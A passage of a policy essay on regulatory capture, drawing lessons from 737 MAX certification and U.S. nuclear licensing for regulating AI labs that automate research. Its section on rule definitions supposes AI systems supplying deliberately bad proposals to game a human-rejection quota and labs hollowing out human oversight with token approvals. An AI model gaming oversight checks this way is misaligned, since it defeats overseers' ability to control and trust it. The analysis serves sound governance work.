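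Penalties in other cases were small compared with what Boeing stood to gain. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle 13 enforcement cases and investigations, and it faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The combined $36 million is less than a fifth of the lowest estimate of the discounts Boeing would have had to give Southwest if simulator training had been required. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports a later settlement of $1.21 million in two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on delegates. From 2015 the FAA also moved towards counselling and training companies instead of punishing them. Enforcement actions by its certification offices fell by 90% between 2012 and 2019. Reiss defends this cooperative approach, but it works less well if a company has little to fear from breaking its commitments.

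### Were the standards too vague?

The MAX fits poorly with the claim that vague standards cause capture, because detailed rules govern much of aircraft certification. After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the plane had complied with those rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that compliance does not guarantee safety, because no set of rules can cover every way complex systems might interact.

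But officials and delegates still had to make judgements within those rules. The table sorts some of the main decisions by the kind of test involved.

| Decision | Test | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the MAX could use older requirements | Is the change "significant"? Is compliance "impractical"? | Standard |
| Whether the rudder cable was safe enough | Do precautions "minimize the hazards" of an engine burst? | Standard |
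| Who should review MCAS | Is the system novel or safety-critical? | Standard |
| How fast pilots would react to a failure | FAA guidance assumes four seconds | Close to a rule |
| Whether to report the simulator test | No requirement to do so | Gap in the rules |
| Whether the sensor alert had to work | It must match the approved design | Rule |

The decision about who should review MCAS did the most damage, because it determined how closely anyone would examine the system. If the FAA had treated MCAS as novel and safety-critical, its own engineers would have had to review it. Neither Boeing nor the FAA treated it that way, and the FAA's acting head later acknowledged that MCAS should have been classed as safety-critical. This supports the argument about AI labs, because the test was general enough that Boeing, which knew more about the system, could influence the answer by how it described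 MCAS.

The four-second assumption, by contrast, shows a weakness of fixed standards. Everyone could understand it, but it was wrong for pilots who faced several alarms at once and didn't know that MCAS existed. In Diver's terms, it was transparent but not congruent. The fixed number also gave Boeing an easy way to show compliance, even after its own test pilot had taken more than twice as long to respond in a simulator. A regulator free to ask how real pilots would behave might have caught the problem, but only if it had seen the simulator result.

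More exact wording would not have helped with the broken alert, because the requirement was already clear. The lack of a reporting rule may have done more harm than vague wording did. If delegates had been required to report any test that a pilot judged catastrophic, the FAA would have learned of the ten-second result in 2012 unless Boeing had broken the law to conceal it. A regulator can therefore combine a standard for judging designs with a fixed rule about what it must be told.

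### Reform and the return of delegated powers

Congress took this approach in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new delegates individually, and it can't delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. According to Fierce Sensors, the act allows larger penalties for putting undue pressure on delegates.

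The act also required a panel of experts to review Boeing's ODA unit and safety culture. The FAA published the panel's report in February 2024. It drew on more than 250 interviews and seven surveys and made 53 recommendations. The panel found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety. More than three years after Congress passed the act, delegates still doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

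By then Boeing was in trouble over a different kind of failure, this time in production. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Factory workers had removed the plug to allow a repair, and Boeing had no record of the removal, although its procedures required one. The bolts were clearly required, so the failure did not stem from a vague standard. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found weaknesses in how the FAA oversaw Boeing's production, said that the agency was still struggling to deal with allegations of undue pressure, and made 16 recommendations.

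The FAA had already taken back some of Boeing's delegated power to issue airworthiness certificates, which every new plane needs to confirm that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing's delegates lost this power for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA gave part of it back, with delegates and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. It had also renewed Boeing's wider ODA authority for three years from June 2025.

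Because Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors approve planes in alternating weeks, the FAA can compare the results. If airlines find more defects in the planes that the delegates approved, the agency will have evidence that delegation is lowering standards. But the comparison covers only how well Boeing builds its planes, so it wouldn't reveal another design flaw like the one in MCAS. Reform of design approval has been slower. In June 2026, two of the 14 recommendations that the DOT Office of Inspector General made in 2021 were still open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule.

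### What carries over to AI

An AI regulator would be tempted to delegate, because so many of the people who can judge a frontier model work at the labs. An official could authorise some of a lab's safety researchers to decide whether a training run was "adequately safe". These researchers would see the evidence early and understand it, but depend on the lab for their pay and promotion, as Boeing's delegates depended on Boeing. Hired auditors would at least not be the lab's employees, even if the lab paid their fees.

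A lab could also copy the way Boeing presented MCAS by calling a much more capable research system an update, and it would have a reason to do so if new systems needed a full review and updates did not. Changes after a review begins would be an even bigger problem than in aviation, since a model's abilities can change during training. A regulator could require a lab to report any large change in test scores, whatever the lab called the change, and send the report to every team whose decisions might depend on it.

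Boeing built about 40 sets of 787 wings without the lightning-protection foil before it had approval to leave the foil out. One FAA official suspected that Boeing did this to pressure the agency, because by then a refusal would cost the company millions of dollars. A senior FAA manager replied that a company may build what it likes at its own financial risk, as long as it doesn't deliver the plane. With automated AI research, the danger can arise while the work is under way, so a regulator would need to decide before a lab spends a billion dollars on a run.

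Aviation's good record with delegation is less relevant to AI because most of a Boeing delegate's work is checking a design against written requirements, using tests that engineers have refined for decades. A delegate at an AI lab would have few such requirements, and would often have to decide what "adequately safe" meant as well as whether the lab had achieved it. The FAA did worst with MCAS and the 787's batteries, where the technology was new and the agency's requirements did not yet adequately cover it. Automated AI research would usually have the same problem.

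Aviation also gets far more feedback. With more than ten million American flights a year, a serious flaw in a common plane is likely to show up soon, and investigators can usually recover the flight recorders. MCAS caused its first crash 17 months after the MAX entered service. Very large training runs are much rarer. If there were 30 in two years and each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 74% chance of no disaster, so two years without an accident would be weak evidence that the regulator's approvals were sound.

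An AI regulator would therefore have to learn more from near misses, which are only useful if people report them fully. The day before the first MAX crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same plane. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening, and the crew regained control by cutting the power to the stabiliser. The captain recorded several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power, so the next crew took off without knowing how the previous crew had regained control.

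## Case-by-case judgment in nuclear licensing

American nuclear law has many detailed requirements, as aviation law does, but it also has a general test almost as vague as "adequately safe". The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allows a reactor to operate only if the regulator finds that it will provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety. Congress has never defined the phrase. Regulators applying it have required expensive changes to half-built plants, but they have also let a plant with a badly corroded reactor run six weeks past an inspection deadline. The wording was the same each time, so something else must explain the difference in strictness.

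### How a reactor gets a licence

Licensing traditionally has two steps, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). A company gets a construction permit, builds the plant, and then applies for a licence to operate it. The regulator must find that protection is adequate before it grants the operating licence.

The company in that case was building Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the regulator at the time, had granted the permit although its expert committee thought there was too little information to show that the reactor would be safe there. The AEC expected to get the missing information during construction. The Court allowed this because the company was building at its own risk and the AEC could still refuse the operating licence. Justice William O. Douglas dissented, warning that once a company had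 spent millions, the momentum would be on its side. Fermi 1 got its licence, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, but this did not harm the public.

Since 1989 a company has also been able to apply for a single licence to build and operate a reactor. Under either procedure, the regulator's engineers study the design and ask the company for more information. An independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, gives its opinion, and opponents can ask for a hearing. The burden of proof is on the company, which has to show that the reactor will be safe.

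Courts have largely let the regulator decide what "adequate" means. In *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a Florida man argued that two reactors planned near Miami needed protection against an attack from Cuba. The commission answered that its safety test concerned accidents and had never covered enemy attack, and the court accepted this. In 1989 a federal appeals court also refused to make the regulator define adequate protection in advance.

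In practice, the regulator presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it meets all the detailed regulations. Officials therefore need the general test mainly for cases the regulations don't cover, such as a new type of reactor or an unexpected crack.

### One agency with two jobs

The US government's first priority after the Second World War was to keep strict control of atomic technology and study its military uses, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the regulatory work of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the AEC responsible for both promoting the new industry and regulating its safety. Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill nuclear power before it was born.

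By the early 1970s critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. At long hearings on emergency cooling systems, some of the government's own experts testified that they doubted the systems would work as the AEC assumed. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. Its regulatory staff became the NRC, which opened in January 1975, and its promotional work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

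The AEC's leniency in the Fermi case may meet the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, a shift of policy towards the industry and against the public interest. But companies didn't have to win the agency over, because Congress had told it to help them. This is better described as a conflict of duties than as capture, and splitting the agency was a sensible response.

### Requirements added during construction

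The same test of adequate protection also let regulators be very strict. In the 1970s utilities often began building before they had finished their designs, and the AEC and then the NRC kept adding requirements as they learned more. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, reported in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that between the early and late 1970s regulation increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41%, the concrete by 27% and the piping by 50%.

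Inflation, high interest rates and poor management also raised costs, so regulation was not the only cause of the industry's troubles. There were also good reasons for some of the added requirements. In 1975 a worker using a candle to look for air leaks started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that disabled much of its safety equipment, and the NRC tightened its fire rules. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, it required many more changes.

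The D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1987) defines "backfitting" as requiring changes to a plant that already has a permit or licence. An early rule let the NRC require a backfit if it would substantially increase protection. In 1985 the NRC added that the benefits must justify the costs. The court struck this version down because it let the agency consider costs improperly, according to ELR's case summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The NRC then rewrote the rule so that costs count only for improvements beyond adequate protection, and the court upheld that version in 1989.

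Suppose a new pump would cost $50 million and prevent expected harm worth $20 million. Officials must require the pump, whatever it costs, if they decide that a plant needs it for adequate protection. If they decide that the plant is already adequately safe, they can't require it, because it would cost more than the harm it would prevent. The rule has therefore made the vague phrase "adequate protection" more important, much as the FAA's treatment of the 737 MAX depended on whether MCAS counted as novel.

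The NRC's response to the Fukushima accident shows how much this classification can vary. In 2012 the commission decided that plants needed portable pumps and generators for extreme events to ensure adequate protection, so it required them without a cost test. In December 2016 its staff proposed making plants protect this equipment against the larger floods and earthquakes identified as possible in new studies. In January 2019 the commission, whose membership had changed since 2012, voted three to two against that requirement. The majority found it unnecessary for adequate protection.

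The requirements added in the 1970s were not corrosive capture, since they made regulation stricter and the utilities fought many of them. They don't look like anticompetitive capture either, because they applied to established companies that were already building plants. A vague standard can produce costly strictness when officials fear an accident more than the industry's complaints.

### Oklo's missing information

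In March 2020 Oklo, a start-up, applied to build a very small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. It would produce about 1.5 megawatts of electricity, while a conventional plant produces around 1,000. The NRC had written most of its rules for water-cooled reactors, and Aurora would use a different technology. In January 2022 the NRC denied the application, saying that Oklo had repeatedly failed to supply enough information about possible accidents and which parts of the reactor mattered for safety. Oklo was free to apply again.

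The NRC refused to license Oklo's Aurora design because it could not tell whether the design was dangerous, which was sufficient grounds under the licensing procedure. Oklo knew far more about the design than the NRC did, but in this case the knowledge gap hurt the company.

Supporters of new reactors saw the denial as evidence that the NRC could not deal with unfamiliar designs. They may have had a point, since a tiny reactor contains much less radioactive material than a large one and might need less analysis. But outsiders can't judge how much less analysis would be enough without the information the NRC said was missing. The denial could have benefited Oklo's competitors, but there is no evidence that any of them sought it, so it does not meet the test for capture.

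### The delayed inspection at Davis-Besse

The best-documented case of the NRC using its judgement leniently is that of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. A thick steel lid covers the plant's reactor, and 69 tubes for the control rods pass through the lid. In early 2001, inspectors at similar plants found cracks running around some of their tubes. If a crack went all the way around, the pressure inside the reactor could shoot the tube out of the lid, and the reactor could lose its cooling water.

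In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of 69 reactors about the problem. It told the 12 at highest risk to inspect by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. The NRC's inspector general examined what followed in a December 2002 report, which Arora attached to a message criticising the agency (*Davis-Besse*, 2013). By mid-November, Davis-Besse was the only high-risk plant without an agreed inspection date. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March 2002, because an extra shutdown would be expensive. Inspectors had found cracks in all six of Davis-Besse's sister plants, which were similar in design.

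NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down. The director of the reactor office wrote that without an inspection, adequate protection "cannot be assured". The agency's lawyers had no objection to the order, and on 21 November it went to the commissioners for their information.

About six days later, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the draft and asked whether the company could offer anything that would make the order unnecessary. FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and take extra precautions in case of an accident. The new date was about halfway between the NRC's deadline and the one the company had wanted.

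On 28 November the staff met to consider the offer and voted twice. In the first vote they chose between the offer and the shutdown order, and three people voted for the order. For the second, a manager asked only whether they expected a tube to shoot out, or another serious safety event, before 16 February, and everyone agreed that this was unlikely. The three dissenters told the director that they didn't feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he accepted FirstEnergy's offer. Staff told the commissioners' assistants in a briefing that the delay did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five safety principles. The agency did not write down its reasons for accepting the offer until a year later.

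The plant shut down on 16 February. Inspectors found cracks in five tubes, and workers then discovered that acid in the leaking water had eaten through the six-inch steel of the lid. Nobody at the NRC had been looking for such damage. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, calls the cavity "pineapple-sized". Only a thin stainless steel lining still covered the hole. It was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had broken and the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted.

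### How much did the owner's costs matter?

The inspector general found that a wish to reduce FirstEnergy's losses drove the delay "in large part". One of the NRC's official goals at the time was to reduce unnecessary burdens on companies, and staff said they considered costs only if safety allowed. The inspector general also thought the NRC had come to demand absolute proof of danger before shutting down a plant, although the law required only a lack of "reasonable assurance" that the plant was safe. The staff had strong reason to think the tubes were leaking, which the plant's licence prohibited, but nobody had yet seen a leak.

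The deadline was also easy to attack. Staff had chosen 31 December because it was practical, and they had no good answer when the commissioners' assistants asked why operating on 5 January would be any worse. The FAA had no scientific basis for retiring pilots at exactly sixty either, but it treated the age as binding. The NRC had invited companies to argue for exceptions, so it had to defend the date against each of them.

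Meserve (2003), writing for the commission as its chair, rejected most of these findings in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. Meserve noted that the staff had agreed unanimously that the delay posed no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. Meserve also argued that it was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion that nobody had known about. The commission accepted only that staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's promises.

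Meserve was right about hindsight, because the corrosion had probably been growing for years and would have been present on 31 December too. But GAO criticised the decision on the information available at the time. Its consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk from the cracks, and even that underestimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. GAO also found that the NRC had no specific guidance for shutdown decisions, so staff had used guidance for amending licences. The NRC (2004) replied that its existing guidance was sufficient in the vast majority of situations.

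The NRC also had inspectors stationed at the plant. They had seen acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid, but did not recognise what these meant and did not fully report them. The agency rated FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. Placing officials inside AI labs may not close the knowledge gap either, since access is of little use to an inspector who doesn't know which signs are important. The NRC later gave its inspectors more training in detecting corrosion and leaks.

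The decision moved policy towards the company's interests, and GAO's findings suggest that it was against the public interest even given the evidence available in 2001. There is also evidence of intent and action. FirstEnergy pressed the NRC about its costs, and in 2006 its nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency to keep the plant running. The subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million. But as with Boeing, deception may explain part of what looks like capture.

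The evidence is weakest on repetition, since this was one decision about one plant, and ten of the other eleven high-risk plants inspected on time or agreed to. The agency's concern about burdens went beyond this case, but it also had a political source. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici had threatened to cut the NRC's budget heavily unless it changed its approach. FirstEnergy's president told the inspector general that a phone call from the NRC would have been enough to make the company shut down before the deadline, so the staff may have given way to a company that would have obeyed them.

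### Japan's regulators before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off its power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed 1,167 people. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and said that the electricity companies had captured their regulators.

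The commission attributed much of this to the regulators' lack of expertise. It argued that because the regulators knew less than the companies, the two sides had effectively switched roles, and the companies set the terms of their own regulation. One of its examples was the long loss of all electrical power that destroyed the reactors. Years earlier, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had told the companies that they did not need to prepare for such a loss, and had then asked them to write the justification. Laffont and Tirole's model doesn't cover this situation, because the regulator was not hiding evidence from anyone. It is closer to Agrell and Gautier's soft capture, in which a regulator passes on a company's analysis because that takes fewer resources than producing its own.

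The commission also found that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and the main regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut off all its power. The regulator did not make TEPCO act. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant's defences, but gave the regulator this figure only four days before the disaster. The power companies' trade association had lobbied for years against stricter requirements.

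In an introduction to the report's English version, Kurokawa blamed Japanese habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. Gerald Curtis, an American scholar of Japanese politics, objected that blaming culture excuses the people who made the decisions. The commission also suspected that the earthquake had damaged important equipment before the tsunami arrived, but Japan's new nuclear regulator concluded in 2014 that the tsunami had caused the loss of power. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to compensate victims, because the tsunami was so much larger than expected that ordering TEPCO to build defences would probably not have prevented the accident.

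These criticisms don't refute the evidence about how the regulators worked, because a regulator can be captured even if a better one would not have prevented a particular disaster. Of the nuclear cases, Japan's comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because the concessions continued for years and the companies deliberately sought them. The main doubt is whether political direction, rather than industry pressure, explains the concessions. The chief regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so officials had their own reasons to be lenient with the industry. In 2012, Japan replaced the regulator with one outside that ministry.

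### The NRC since 2025

President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), argued that the agency had been much too strict. It contrasts the 133 completed reactors that the government authorised between 1954 and 1978 with the two authorised since then that have entered commercial operation. Falling demand for new plants and high construction costs contributed to the decline, so the comparison doesn't show how much of it the regulator caused.

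The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and at most a year to decide on extending the life of old ones, with extra time only if the applicant caused the delay. The NRC took almost 22 months to deny Oklo's application. Under the new limit, it would have had to decide sooner or show that Oklo caused the delay. When officials are unsure whether a reactor is adequately safe, a deadline might lead them to refuse earlier or to stop asking questions, even though the safety standard stays the same.

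The NRC also had to cut staff, though not necessarily in licensing new reactors, and strictly limit its demands for design changes once construction has begun. Its mission would include "facilitating nuclear power", which brings back part of the AEC's old double task. The change in mission follows a law that Congress passed in 2024 with large majorities of both parties.

In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a commissioner whom Biden had made chairman and whose term ran until 2029. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the White House did not accuse Hanson of any of these. It said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Whether or not the dismissal was legal, it gave other commissioners reason to think they could lose their jobs for strict decisions.

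### Rewriting the regulations

The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its regulations. On 1 July 2026, the NRC proposed 17 changes to licensing and oversight, from emergency planning to where companies can build, according to Power Magazine. The NRC called this its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades. Writing in September for a group that supports new reactors, Greenwald said the agency had nearly finished proposing the new rules (*NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*).

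Finishing the rules has taken longer. The first major change to reactor regulation under the order became final in October (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). It lets companies support their applications with test data from reactors that the Energy or War Department has overseen. They must still meet the NRC's requirements and explain how the commercial reactor differs from the tested one. Another final rule is meant to settle most contested hearings in about a year, according to Newsroom America. But a September timetable from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed 31 March 2027 as the date for a rule on protecting certain nuclear materials, four months after the order's deadline.

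Several of the changes affect people who might object to a lenient decision. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November the NRC limited its independent safety committee to safety-significant issues, such as those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" reactors. Someone must now decide what counts as novel, the kind of decision that went badly wrong with MCAS. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) mentions an overhaul of the programme through which staff can formally disagree. That programme replaced the one that the three Davis-Besse dissenters chose not to use. Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) reports that the NRC has also proposed changing how it sets new requirements for existing plants.

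The NRC has also proposed to replace a standard with a rule. For 50 years, plants have had to keep radiation below a fixed limit and "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle adopted around the world, as ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) notes. The NRC wants to drop the second requirement to reduce "subjectivity" and says adequate protection will remain, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear regulators remove requirement*. Plants would then have a clearer and lighter duty, because they could stop reducing radiation once they were below the limit.

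### Political direction or industry influence?

All of this helps the nuclear industry, as the government openly says, but that alone does not make it regulatory capture. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) lists supporting the industry among the order's aims. The NRC says that executive orders "necessitated" its changes to environmental reviews, and that the changes should save companies money.

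There are signs of industry influence. Oklo's chief executive attended the signing of the order with executives from other nuclear companies, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had previously sat on Oklo's board. But these contacts don't show who persuaded whom. The president had his own reasons for wanting more reactors, including competition with other countries and the electricity needs of AI companies, and Congress had already told the NRC not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily.

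It is also too early to say whether the public will lose. According to the order, other energy sources carry risks too, such as air pollution, and an agency that blocks safe reactors may cause deaths by keeping dirtier plants open. Individual licences will provide better evidence. If the NRC begins to approve applications with gaps like those it found in Oklo's, and nothing about the designs justifies the change, critics will have a stronger case that policy has moved against the public interest. They would still have to show that companies, and not just the White House, were responsible.

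Pressure to be lenient may affect an official in much the same way whether it comes from a company or from the government. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a legislature prevents capture by rewarding an agency for reporting bad news. If a government punishes strictness instead, a company hardly needs to offer officials anything for lenient treatment. Many remedies for capture also assume that elected politicians want the regulator to resist the industry, so they won't work if the politicians want the opposite.

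### What decided the direction

The regulator knew less than the company in all of these cases, but it did not always favour the company. One important difference was who had the burden of proof. Oklo had to prove that its reactor would be safe, so missing information led to a refusal. At Davis-Besse, according to the inspector general, staff behaved as if they had to prove that the plant was dangerous, so missing information led to permission. Officials who think a plant has a 30% chance of being unsafe would refuse it under the first approach and allow it under the second.

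Money already spent also matters. When the NRC refused Oklo a license, the company lost time and future business, but it had no operating plant to shut down. Shutting Davis-Besse would have cost FirstEnergy money immediately and might have reduced the winter electricity supply in northwestern Ohio, all to lower the chance of an accident that was already unlikely. Regulators don't always give in to such pressure. In the 1970s, the NRC imposed costly changes on half-built plants. But Congress had just separated it from the promoters of nuclear power, and then Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island made the danger obvious.

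Political pressure made the NRC stricter after accidents and more lenient when presidents or legislators demanded it. This supports the first premise of the argument about AI labs, since the words "adequate protection" left officials free to be strict or lenient. It gives weaker support to the claim that a knowledge gap lets companies move decisions in their favour. Japan is good evidence for that claim, and Davis-Besse is partial evidence, but Oklo is evidence against it.

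### Reactors and training runs

Like an unusual reactor, a very large AI training run is expensive and has few precedents, and the company running it knows the details best. An AI regulator could follow nuclear licensing and refuse any run that the lab had not shown to be safe. It would need to do this before the run began, because officials who found a problem halfway through would face the same pressure as the staff at Davis-Besse. If a run used $3 million of computing power a day, stopping it for six weeks would cost the lab $126 million.

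The two-step licence is harder to copy for AI because a model can become dangerous during training. An unfinished reactor without fuel can't melt down, so the AEC could let Fermi 1's builders begin with questions unanswered. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a series of permits, each covering a limited amount of training, with new tests required before the next permit is issued.

Engineers can also predict much more about a reactor than AI labs can about a model. They know the physics, and they have failure records for valves and pumps even if the whole design is new. The NRC could predict cracks at Davis-Besse because six similar plants had them. AI labs have no comparable theory for predicting which abilities a larger model will gain. But their models may share weaknesses, so an AI regulator could copy the NRC's practice: when a fault is found at one company, ask every company with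 a similar system to check for it. Davis-Besse shows why those checks should also look for other faults.

The largest difference between licensing reactors and licensing AI research is time. A reactor runs for decades, so a two-year review is a small part of its life. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found in November 2026, it will grow 32-fold during the 18 months the NRC is now allowed for licensing a reactor. An AI regulator would have to decide in weeks, with less evidence than the NRC had about Aurora. If it had to be sure of safety, it might refuse nearly every large run, and the labs would then have a strong reason to ask politicians to change the standard or replace the officials applying it.

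## Whether fixed rules resist capture better

The fourth premise of the argument about AI labs is that a fixed rule would leave less room for influence than a standard does. A rule removes many chances to influence decisions, but it makes influence over its drafting much more valuable.

Suppose labs propose 30 dangerous training runs over several years, all of which a sound regulator would refuse. Under a standard, labs have a 10% chance of getting each one approved anyway. Under a rule, they have a 20% chance of getting the text written so weakly that all 30 are legal, and otherwise the rule stops every one. On average the standard lets through three dangerous runs and the rule lets through six, but the standard has a 96% chance of letting through at least one, compared with 20% for the rule. The rule is therefore better if a single run could cause a catastrophe, and the standard is better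 if the harm adds up run by run. The numbers are invented, and the 30 cases would not be fully independent, since an official who gives in once may find it harder to refuse the next lab.

### What a rule makes visible

A fixed rule could forbid AI systems from starting experiments above a certain size without a human's signature. Anyone with the lab's logs could then check for unsigned experiments above that size. A court could do the same without deciding how safe is safe enough, a question that American courts have mostly left to the regulator in nuclear cases. California's SB 53 can protect employees who reasonably believe that their lab is breaking the law, and they can be more confident of that when the law sets a numerical limit.

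Fixed rules also make favours harder to hide. Before changing a rule, a federal agency generally has to publish the proposal, invite comments and consider them. An agency that wanted to double the size limit for one lab would normally have to do so publicly, and the lab's competitors would have a reason to object. If Congress had written the limit into a statute, the agency could not change it. An official who applies the standard "adequately safe" can do one lab the same favour by reading its evidence generously, and outsiders may not notice.

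All this depends on someone seeing the logs and acting on them. When Boeing's sensor alert turned out not to work on most 737 MAX planes, the requirement was clear, yet the House committee knew of no action by the FAA more than a year after the agency had confirmed the problem. Outsiders can rarely force an agency to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. A captured agency can therefore choose not to enforce even a strict rule.

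### The lab that is "not fully automated"

Industry can shape a rule through its definitions, exemptions and thresholds. Definitions are probably the easiest of these to influence, because changing one or two words looks technical and rarely makes the news.

A law might ban "fully automated AI research" and define it as research in which AI systems choose, run and evaluate experiments without human approval. Suppose a lab lets its AI systems do all three, but an employee approves each step. The systems produce 2,880 steps in an eight-hour shift, so the employee has ten seconds for each and relies on a summary that another AI system wrote. The employee rejects nothing all year. The lab can still truthfully report that its research is not fully automated under this definition.

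The regulator could amend the rule to require at least ten minutes per approval. The lab might then bundle 60 steps into one approval, or hire 60 reviewers who know as little as the first. Requiring reviewers to reject a minimum share of proposals would be worse, since the AI systems could supply a few bad ones to be rejected. A requirement of "meaningful human oversight" would catch the ten-second approvals, but it is a standard, so an official would have to decide what is meaningful in each lab.

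Whether this counts as capture depends on how the definition came about. If legislators wrote "without human approval" because they hadn't thought of a reviewer who approves in ten seconds, the lab has found a loophole. If the labs pressed for those words because they knew a token approval would satisfy them, and the public is worse off, it looks much more like capture. The labs would have had to influence the legislators only once, and the official who later enforces the definition may be honest.

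Thresholds have a similar weakness. A limit of 10^25 operations per training run, for example, does not stop a lab from doing twenty runs of 5 × 10^24 each, which add up to ten times the limit. A fixed limit also gets looser as methods improve. If labs needed half as much computing power each year to reach a given ability, then after three years a run at one-eighth of the limit could produce a model as capable as one that originally required the full limit. The industry could get this looser rule without lobbying for it, just by making sure that nobody updated the number.

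### Who brings the evidence when agencies draft rules

Wagner feared that companies would overwhelm an agency with technical material while it wrote a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in American AI policy. They collected 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI from ten agencies, along with 2,664 substantial public comments on them. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked its performance against documents they had labelled by hand, and compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length.

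Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual firms, so companies may be submitting some of their evidence through them.

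The researchers expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, as an earlier analysis of public-health comments had found, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society organisations. However, an exploratory analysis found that when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

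Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. That conclusion is fair, but their design could miss much of what worried Wagner. Her concern was the volume of material, and comparing comments at equal length removes differences in volume. They also left out reports and other supplements attached to comments, which is where a company would put a thousand pages of data. Counting citations also doesn't show whose comments changed the outcome. Tran and colleagues mention research on 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, as well as studies in which businesses had more influence on final rules than other commenters.

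When agencies draft AI rules in public, they at least receive evidence from people with no stake in the labs, whereas an official who licenses a training run might see only the lab's application. This favours fixed rules, provided that the agency writes them through the public process and hasn't already made the important choices in private meetings.

### Two bills to ban self-improving AI

The two best-known proposals of 2026 for a ban both contain a good deal of discretion, in different places, even though a ban looks like the firmest rule available.

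In late September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), which relies on CNBC's report of a summary, says the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. Labs could resume such work only once the federal government had guardrails in place and an agency had approved. The bill would also create a regulator to write safety rules and license training and deployment.

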